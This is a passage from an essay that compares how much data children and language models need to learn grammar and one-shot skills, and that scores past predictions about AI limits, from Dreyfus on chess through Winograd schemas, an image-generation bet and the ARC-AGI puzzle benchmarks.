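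Saba's best example is the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too small." Here "it" refers to the suitcase, but if "small" becomes "big", "it" refers to the trophy. He claims that the two versions are statistically equivalent, since "small" and "big" occur in the same contexts equally often. Even if they do, they combine differently with the rest of the sentence. Text about packing often describes objects as too big for a container, but rarely as too small. A model that learns such relations has statistical evidence about what "it" refers to.

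He also estimates that a learner would need about 40 million variations of the sentence, because it would have to learn about bags, suitcases and briefcases separately. That would be true of a learner that only stored sentences in a table, but a network represents words that occur in similar contexts by similar lists of numbers, so some of what it learns about suitcases carries over to briefcases. By 2019, language models with further training on similar problems got about 90% of a standard set of such sentences right.

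Saba's last argument is about descriptions that refer to the same thing but differ in meaning. Aristotle was the tutor of Alexander the Great, but someone can know that Aristotle was Aristotle without knowing whom he taught. Saba thinks networks can't represent the difference because they work only with numbers. However, a network receives "Aristotle" and "the tutor of Alexander the Great" as different tokens and normally represents them differently, so it doesn't have to treat them as interchangeable.

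Saba is right that writers leave out a lot, and some of what they omit, such as how hard to grip an egg, may appear nowhere in text. But that is a limit of the data, as in Bender and Koller's octopus example.

### A child's words and a model's words

The remaining argument is about the quantity of data. Yang and colleagues collect three estimates of how many words children hear by the age of five: 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million, and 6 to 60 million. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) use a figure of about 50 million and say that developers typically train large language models on trillions of words. One trillion words is 20,000 times their figure for a child.

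The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The main test contains 67,000 pairs of sentences covering 12 areas of English grammar. Individual people agree with the expected answer nearly 90% of the time, and the majority view of 20 people agrees with it 96% of the time. Over the first three rounds, the best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. The 2026 challenge adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

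The models didn't learn under quite the same conditions as a child. They typically went through their data several times, and some winners saw very little speech addressed to children. GPT-BERT also practised filling in hidden words using the rest of the sentence on both sides. The best model trained only to predict the next word scored just 75% with 100 million words. Bazin and colleagues conclude that small models haven't refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument or shown that grammar must be inborn.

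These scores also suggest that the enormous ratio exaggerates how much more text a model needs than a child to learn grammar. Going from 10 million to 100 million words added five points. If every tenfold increase added as much, GPT-BERT would reach 90% with about 600 million words, 12 times as many as a five-year-old has heard. The true number may be much higher, because gains tend to shrink and the hardest constructions improve least. But large language models also learn history, programming and dozens of languages from their trillions of words, so we can't assume they need all of those words to learn English grammar.

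### One child's camera, and a network with a head start

Children also see what people are talking about. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of six and 25 months, together with transcripts of what people said. The video covers about 1% of the child's waking hours. One part of the network turned a video frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for an utterance. Training made the two lists similar when the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and different when they didn't.

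The researchers then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four pictures. It chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It also recognised some objects in pictures unlike those in the video, though less reliably. The network began without concepts of objects or any rule for learning words, so a small part of one child's experience is enough to connect some words with things. But people had already transcribed the speech, so the network did not have to find words in a stream of sound. The test also covered mainly names of visible objects and no grammar.

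Another approach is to give the network a better starting point. In 2025 Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths began with a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every grammar in advance and updates these probabilities as sentences arrive. The initial probabilities, called a prior, favour some grammars over others, and McCoy and Griffiths used them to generate thousands of small artificial languages. They trained a network on a few examples from each language, and after each attempt they adjusted its starting parameters so that it would learn the next language better. The network ended up favouring the same kinds of pattern as the Bayesian learner, without having explicit rules built into it.

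Afterwards the network could learn new artificial languages from very few examples, like the Bayesian learner, but much faster. It also learned English from several million words of speech to children somewhat better than a network with random starting parameters. The improvement was small, and Bowers has objected that the prior didn't make the network much more data-efficient on English. The experiment shows that an inductive bias can be placed in an ordinary network's starting parameters, but it doesn't identify the bias that lets children learn language so quickly.

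Yang and colleagues tried giving networks one of three other biases: practice with nested brackets, information about how the words of a sentence depend on one another, or a memory that at first favoured recent words. Each helped with some kinds of sentence, but again none consistently closed the gap on the constructions in their test.

### One example is enough

Outside language, children often learn from one or two examples. In *Will A.I. Ever Be Smarter Than a Four-Year-Old?* (Smithsonian magazine, 2019), the psychologist Alison Gopnik describes experiments with a box that plays music when someone places certain objects on it. After seeing that two matching blocks start the box and two different ones don't, 18-month-olds choose a new matching pair to make it play. Gopnik thinks these children combine abstract ideas about how things work with the ability to learn patterns from data.

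Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, became the standard test of this ability for machines. In the one-shot version, a person or program sees a single example of an unfamiliar character and must find the same character among 20 drawn by someone else. In 2015 Lake and colleagues reported that people made errors on 4.5% of trials and a convolutional network on 13.5%. Their program, which used a causal model of pen strokes like the one they attribute to people, made errors on 3.3%.

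This was good evidence that the right structure can replace a lot of data. Networks later did very well on an easier version of the test, in which the alternatives came from different alphabets. But in 2019 Lake and colleagues found that the networks still did worse than people on the original version, and that few could also draw new examples or invent characters, as the 2015 program could.

In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. This quick in-context learning follows slow learning during training, so the model is a fairer match for an adult, who also has years of practice with other letters.

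Stephanie Chan and colleagues used Omniglot in 2022 to study where this ability comes from. They trained transformers on sequences of characters and labels, then tested them on new characters whose labels appeared only in the input. The transformers learned to use the examples in the input when the training data, like language, contained many rare characters and tended to repeat a character several times in quick succession. When every character was common and evenly spread, the transformers stored the labels in their parameters instead of learning from the examples. A learner can thus acquire one-shot learning from data, without a designer specifying pen strokes, but it needs many training examples to do so.

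### What the extra data pays for

A need for more data is a limit in principle only if no obtainable amount would be enough. For the constructions in Yang and colleagues' test, enough data can be obtained, because GPT-5.4 has learned distinctions that children's limited evidence was supposed to leave open. There may still not be enough for abilities whose data are scarcer than text, or for those where the need for data grows exponentially.

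A missing inductive bias is a better explanation of the difference in grammar. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that when a model is trained on only about as many words as a child encounters, its behaviour depends mainly on its architecture, training method and starting parameters. BabyLM results are therefore evidence about particular designs, and another design might do much better. Researchers haven't found such a design, and the biases they borrowed from linguistics and psychology have helped only a little.

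An inborn bias would itself have come from evolution, so the two explanations don't compete. Evolution's contribution does make the usual comparison unfair to networks that start with random parameters. But we can't treat all of a language model's training as equivalent to evolution, because the genome is small and contains no English sentences. Whatever the genome supplies for learning language must therefore be fairly compact and work for any language, which gives some reason to hope that engineers could build it in or find it by a search like McCoy and Griffiths's.

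Some of the difference may also come from children asking questions, testing things, and paying attention to who is speaking and why, whereas most BabyLM models only read. Sight alone can't explain the difference, because blind children learn language too, as Yang and colleagues note. A model that could choose what to ask and get an answer might need fewer words, and researchers can test this without settling how much grammar is inborn.

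## How predictions of limits have turned out

Since the 1960s, people have been predicting what machines would fail to do, and we can now check many of those predictions. To judge one fairly, we have to know which systems it covered and what kind of system eventually did the task. Some critics meant only larger versions of the same model, others meant all current networks, and a few meant anything that learns from data. The record begins with predictions about chess and includes Minsky and Papert's guess about hidden layers, Chomsky's remark about impossible languages, and the barriers that Apple's researchers inferred from their puzzles.

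### Chess

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess. He thought this was because a strong player sees at once which part of the board matters and calculates only there, while a program has to examine moves by rule, and there are far too many to examine. Two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him. Dreyfus insisted, fairly, that he had only described the programs of 1965, but his argument did suggest that examining moves by rule wouldn't get much further. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second.

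Dreyfus was attacking symbolic AI, so his mistake doesn't count against critics of statistical learning. He may even have been right that people rely on quick judgement. In 2024 researchers at DeepMind trained a transformer to choose chess moves without looking ahead, and it played online blitz against people at about grandmaster strength. It learned from a conventional program's ratings of positions, but its play relied on something like the judgement Dreyfus had described.

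On his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander recalls a bolder prediction, made in 1979 by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Hofstadter thought that any program able to beat a grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it would rather write poetry. Deep Blue could beat a grandmaster but couldn't play checkers. People play chess with the same mind they use for everything else, and Hofstadter assumed that a machine would have to as well.

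### Trophies, keys and tables

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a replacement for the Turing test. It uses sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where changing "big" to "small" changes what "it" refers to. They are called Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who published an early example in 1972. Levesque wanted sentences in which counting how often words occur together wouldn't help. He argued that a machine that got them right would very probably be doing what we would call thinking in a person.

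In a 2016 contest the best program got 58% right, not much better than guessing. By 2019 language models had reached 90%, but accidental clues in the questions probably helped them. On a larger set designed to remove such clues, the same kind of model got 79% and people got 94%. Levesque's co-author Ernest Davis, Marcus and others later accepted that machines had beaten the challenge, and concluded that it had been a poor test of common sense. They may be right, but their conclusion would have been more convincing if they had stated it before a machine passed.

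Marcus's own lists of errors are more useful because he drew an explicit conclusion from them. In January 2020 he gave GPT-2 the openings of simple passages to continue. It gave the total as five when a passage described two trophies on a table and then added another. It also continued a passage about someone who grew up in Hamburg by saying that the person spoke fluent English. Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of John Locke's idea that the mind starts as a blank slate. He wrote that the idea had so far failed the test, and that it was "time to consider investing in different approaches".

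Two years later Alexander tried the prompts again on an advanced version of GPT-3. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he counts five to seven of nine GPT-2 failures as fixed, depending on how strictly one judges. He also tested the newer model on six of the original GPT-3's errors, taken from a list Marcus and Davis published in August 2020. In one, the original GPT-3 wrote that "you" die after drinking cranberry juice containing a teaspoon of grape juice. The newer model got four of the six clearly right, and Alexander gave it half a point for a fifth.

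He tried examples similar to the GPT-2 prompts, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's wording. But he was lenient. When the model gave the wrong location for some keys left in a pub, he rephrased the question until it answered correctly. He also blamed the wording for most of the remaining errors.

Marcus replied that the models were now more likely to get any given example right, but that he saw no reason to think they had acquired a model of the world. He offered to bet that within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Astral Codex Ten explains that Alexander turned the bet down because he expected the same. They disagreed about what such failures would mean. Alexander had put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%, and nobody would conclude that she lacked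 an essential part of a mind. One child is a small sample, but the comparison does show that silly mistakes alone don't show that a component is missing.

In January 2022, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because nobody writes this down. Within about a year, language models were correctly predicting that the object would move. By then his example was on the internet, but the models also gave correct answers for other objects and surfaces. People do write about drinks on trays and luggage on carts, and a model can learn the general fact from many such passages. LeCun had underestimated the text data, but he expected a network to learn this fact from video, so he wasn't claiming that it was beyond statistical learning.

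### A fox wearing lipstick

Alexander had gone back to Marcus's lists because of an argument about image generators. In 2022 OpenAI's DALL-E 2 tended to draw the requested things but arrange them incorrectly. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix this. A reader called Vitor replied that the problem required "an actual internal world model", and that truly solving it seemed as hard as building a complete human-level AI. In June they bet $100 on it.

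The terms appear in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025, the best image generator available would get five prompts:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
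- in pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

The generator would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, one of the ten was right in every detail. The pictures could show robots instead of people, because some generators blocked pictures of people. If the two men disagreed, gwern would decide.

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had already won, because he thought Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. His readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, asked ten of its workers. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. The ten split evenly over whether a globe on the llama's rump was a bell, and none thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. Comparing the two systems on the same prompts, the workers preferred Imagen on three and DALL-E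 2, which had prompted the bet, on two. Alexander agreed to wait. (Surge gives the stake as $3,000, but Alexander's own account says $100.)

| Date | System | Prompts met | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
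| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, confirmed by gwern |

GPT-4o got all five right on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and counted a basketball of doubtful color as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

The next day Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, conceded the bet but denied that AI had mastered composition. He argued that anything published in 2022 could have entered the training data, and that developers can produce extra examples to fix a known problem. When he asked GPT-4o to draw five figures in a line, including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, it failed four times in a row. He blamed "limitations inherent in LLMs" and predicted that people would still easily find such failures in December 2027.

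Five prompts can't establish mastery, as Marcus says, and Alexander himself found a failure when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven in one picture. But contamination is a weak explanation for the result, because the prompts had been public since 2022 and DALL-E 3 still failed three of them in January 2024. Marcus also reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a new scene of the same kind, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Vitor's claim looks wrong, because either these pictures didn't need a world model or GPT-4o had enough of one.

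The fix took three years, not the few months Alexander had expected. It also involved a change in design, though he had expected greater size to be enough. DALL-E 2 was a separate image generator that worked from a summary of the prompt, whereas GPT-4o produces images with the same network that processes the text.

### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, in 2019. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The puzzles require only what developmental psychologists think infants start with, such as a sense of objects, number and goals. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers is little help. By 2024, when he helped set up a prize for solving ARC, he was arguing that enlarging language models wouldn't make them intelligent in this sense.

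That looked right for a while. GPT-4o, though vastly larger than GPT-2, scored only about 5%. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, which had learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with much more computing power. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025, and Marcus cited the poor scores on it in his reply to Alexander. About a year later Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on the original set, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

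ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. People solved all of them, while every leading model scored below 1%. The scoring, which The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, is strict:

score on a level = (person's actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

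The person used for comparison is the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes 100 actions where that player took 10 gets 1%, and one that finishes every level with 26% more actions than the player gets about 63%. A low score can therefore mean that a model solved the games but used more actions than the player.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The table lists scores from ARC Prize's common harness separately from scores from harnesses that use a company's own memory settings.

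| Date (2026) | Model | ARC Prize's common harness | With the company's memory settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the 7.8% score to a harness that discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's settings kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) calls the overall gain a tripling. A rise from 7.8% to 38.3% would be nearly fivefold, so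 those two scores may not be strictly comparable.

Both scores for Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Chollet objects to a harness built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but he accepts general settings that every customer can use. This distinction seems reasonable, because preserving a model's reasoning adds no advice about the games. A hand-built strategy can contain such advice. With one, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the strategy's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

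ARC Prize also reports that Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the situation and planning. Together, these are close to the explicit world model that Marcus says intelligence needs, and Astra made them without being given the games' rules.

Some of the progress may come from practice at this kind of game. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. OpenAI had even longer to prepare. Still, the speed of progress surprised people who followed the test closely. In July, Alberto wondered in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* how a model that worked on unsolved mathematics could fail games that most people beat. He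 joked that the test would be solved by the end of the year if the trend on the chart continued, but with OpenAI's memory settings it took two months.

### What Marcus got right

Gary Marcus's most ridiculed essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), also contains his best predictions. Marcus argued that neural networks would keep making things up and failing on unusual cases, and that making them larger wouldn't be enough. Sam Altman, Yann LeCun and Elon Musk all mocked the essay in public.

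Language models still make things up. In 2022 Marcus quoted a model's false claim that some experts recommend eating a sock after meditation to help the brain recover. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the best model on a test of factual recall and hallucination scored 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. The score combines knowledge with false answers, so it doesn't measure how often the model invents things, but it is far below what a reliable model would score.

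His example of an unusual case was a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road. The Witness results, the bicycle without wheels and the robot that began the four-block Tower of Hanoi with a move for three blocks are failures of this kind. They support the claim that networks are unreliable in unusual cases, but not the stronger claim that networks can't cope with anything new, since the games in Astra's test were new to it.

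Marcus argued that the scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, and that they measured word prediction instead of understanding. He thought progress would "very likely" need symbols as well. He cited a contest in which a symbolic program had beaten the best neural entries by about three to one at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time.

By early 2025 Marcus was claiming that he had been right. "Pure scaling has not worked," he wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), noting that Microsoft's chief executive had also begun to say that scaling laws weren't laws of physics. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, published the same month, he admitted that his 2022 essay hadn't anticipated how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research would work, and he counted GPT-4 as one huge advance since the essay.

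I think the scaling claim was partly right. Developers did turn to reinforcement learning and long chains of thought, and much of the later progress came from these methods. But they switched partly because the new methods were a cheaper way to improve models, and nobody knows what a much larger model trained only on text would have done. The claim was also about only one way of training models, so it can be true even if statistical machine learning has no limit in principle.

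One of Marcus's older challenges was still open at the end of 2024. In 2014 he had proposed that a model watch a new film and explain why the characters act as they do and why a line is funny. He named this challenge when Hoffmann asked him about benchmarks in *Not on the Best Path*. He thought models sometimes got it right, but far less reliably than an average person.

### Predictions from the training objective

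Another way to predict failures is to start from how a model learns instead of how people think. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model trained to predict internet text should do better when the correct answer is likely text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is. It should also do better on tasks that are common online. They expected these effects even on tasks with one correct answer, where likelihood ought to make no difference.

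A shift cipher moves every letter along the alphabet by the same number of places. A model that has decoded most of a message but is unsure of the next word will lean towards the word that usually comes next, which helps if the sentence is ordinary but leads to errors if it is odd. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When reversing a list of words, it was correct 97% of the time for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones.

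Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 correctly translated 42% of sentences into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but only 23% into a rare form that was no more complicated.

McCoy and colleagues had tested their theory on models that already existed, so the next generation provided a better test. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, which had been trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It did much better than the earlier models, especially on rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%). But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

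Some of the other differences remained but were harder to see. o1 used many more tokens on the rare acronyms than on the common ones. It also sorted words better into alphabetical order than into reverse order once the words all began with the same letter. McCoy and colleagues suggest that removing the effect entirely might require a component that doesn't use probabilities, such as one that runs Python code.

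These predictions lasted longer than most of the critics', partly because they were more modest. McCoy and colleagues said that some cases would be harder for models than others, and explicitly did not say that models couldn't do them. A model can improve enormously without contradicting that claim, so the predictions' success is not evidence of a limit. It does suggest that the training objective is a better guide to a model's errors than a list of what human thinking involves.

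### Optimists and their dates

Believers in AI have also made poor predictions. In 1958 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who helped create the Logic Theorist, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years. In 2016 Hinton told a conference that people should "stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Nautilus pointed out in 2022 that deep learning hadn't replaced a single radiologist.

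Hinton said in 2025 that he had been thinking only of reading scans, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He had treated reading scans as the radiologist's whole job, but radiologists also use the patient's history, which the image-reading systems of the time mostly ignored. Hofstadter had made the opposite mistake by assuming that one task required everything a person brings to it.

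Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Three months after that date, the leading models were scoring below 1% on games that untrained people could solve. Missed dates like this one are evidence that progress is hard to forecast, but they aren't evidence of whether it will stop.

### The record scored

The table covers the predictions of limits. "Scaling alone" means that the claim was only about enlarging existing models.

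| Date and source | Claim | Premise about minds | Scope | Outcome | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965, Dreyfus | No program plays even amateur chess, and counting out moves won't get much further | Good players see what matters without counting | Symbolic programs | First part true at the time, second part wrong | Symbolic search |
| 1979, Hofstadter | A program that beats grandmasters will be generally intelligent | Chess draws on the whole mind | Any program | Wrong | Symbolic search |
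| 2011, Levesque | A machine that passes Winograd schemas is very probably thinking | Understanding pronouns takes knowledge of the world | Any program | Machines passed, and critics then rejected the test | Language models with further training |
| January 2020, Marcus | GPT-2's errors count against the blank slate | Minds start with structure | Learning without built-in structure | Five to seven of nine errors repaired, general claim open | A later GPT-3 |
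| August 2020, Marcus and Davis | GPT-3 has a poor grasp of the world, so nobody can trust what it says | Understanding requires a model of the world | Current networks | About 4.5 of six errors repaired, distrust still justified | A later GPT-3 |
| January 2022, LeCun | No model trained on text will learn that objects move with the table | People learn physics by watching | Learning from text | Wrong | Language models |
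| March 2022, Marcus | Scaling won't be enough | Minds manipulate symbols | Scaling alone | Partly right | Reinforcement learning and chain of thought |
| March 2022, Marcus | Networks will keep fabricating and failing on unusual cases | Reliable thought needs abstract rules | Current networks | Right so far | Nothing yet |
| June 2022, Vitor | Composing pictures correctly is as hard as human-level AI | Composition requires a world model | Current networks | Wrong for the five agreed prompts | A network for both text and images |
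| 2024, Chollet | Larger language models won't learn to solve new kinds of puzzle | Intelligence is efficient learning of new skills | Scaling alone | Partly right | Reasoning models |
| 2024, McCoy and colleagues | Models do worse when the right answer is unlikely text | None | Models trained to predict text | Right, but the effect is weaker in o1 | A reasoning model |
| 2025, Marcus | Failures of composition will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 | Wholes must be built from their parts | Language models | Not yet due | Nothing yet |

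The claims about particular tasks did badly, and the claims about reliability or about scaling alone did better. This record gives less support than it may seem to for concluding that the next claim about a particular task will fail too, or that there is probably no limit in principle.

### How much a repaired failure proves

The cases are not a random sample, because critics publish the errors they find, developers work on those errors, and the repairs become widely known. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so they may fail a question once and pass it the next time. Suppose a model gets each question right 60% of the time. If a critic lists only its failures and someone asks the same model those questions again, it will get about 60% of them right without having improved. Some of Alexander's repairs may have been of this kind, although the later GPT-3 was better.

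People on both sides have also changed their claims. After machines passed the Winograd schemas, critics decided the test had been too easy. When larger models stopped being enough, many who had said that scale was everything began to count reinforcement learning as another kind of scaling. But critics who offer a new example aren't always changing their claim. In June 2022, three years before GPT-4o drew the fox, Marcus had told Alexander that the general kind of failure mattered, not the particular prompt.

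It is easier to hold people to predictions that have dates. Marcus has made one for the end of 2027, although he would need to define "easy to find". In 2022 Alexander made several, including a 66% chance that some deep-learning language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning before 2030. But even he put only a 40% chance on human-level AI arriving without another change of paradigm.

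Marcus also replies that the repairs prove him right because developers made them by adding symbolic parts. His example is the "rule-based reward system" behind DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. In training, a conventional program checks some of the model's answers. This checker is symbolic, but it only marks which answers are right, and the network has to learn how to reach them. The example supports Marcus's claim that predicting text wouldn't be enough by itself, but it counts against the claim that a network can't learn to follow rules.

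Tools that a model uses while it works, such as a code interpreter, support his view better, because the symbolic part then does some of the task. But none of the repaired failures in the table clearly depended on such a tool.

We can see how much depends on these questions from an example with invented numbers. Suppose that we start with even odds on whether there is a barrier, and that each repaired failure is 1.5 times as likely if there is no barrier. After five independent repairs, the odds against a barrier are

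1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 7.6 to 1

which is a probability of 88%. But perhaps one new training method repaired all five failures at once. They then amount to a single observation, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the probability is only 60%.

The figure of 1.5 is disputed. Marcus thinks the barrier lies in unfamiliar cases, and that developers can always patch a failure once someone has published it. If he is right, repairs are equally likely with or without a barrier, so even fifty of them wouldn't change the odds. New games and private tests such as Witness are better evidence, because developers can't prepare for them in the same way.

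Failures that persist have to count too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers repair a failure within three years 90% of the time if there is no barrier and 60% of the time if there is one. A repair is then 1.5 times as likely without a barrier, as before, but a failure is four times as likely to last three years with one (40% against 10%). One such failure would lower the 88% to 65%. Fabrication has lasted longer than three years, though Kalai's argument about how developers grade models could explain this without a barrier.
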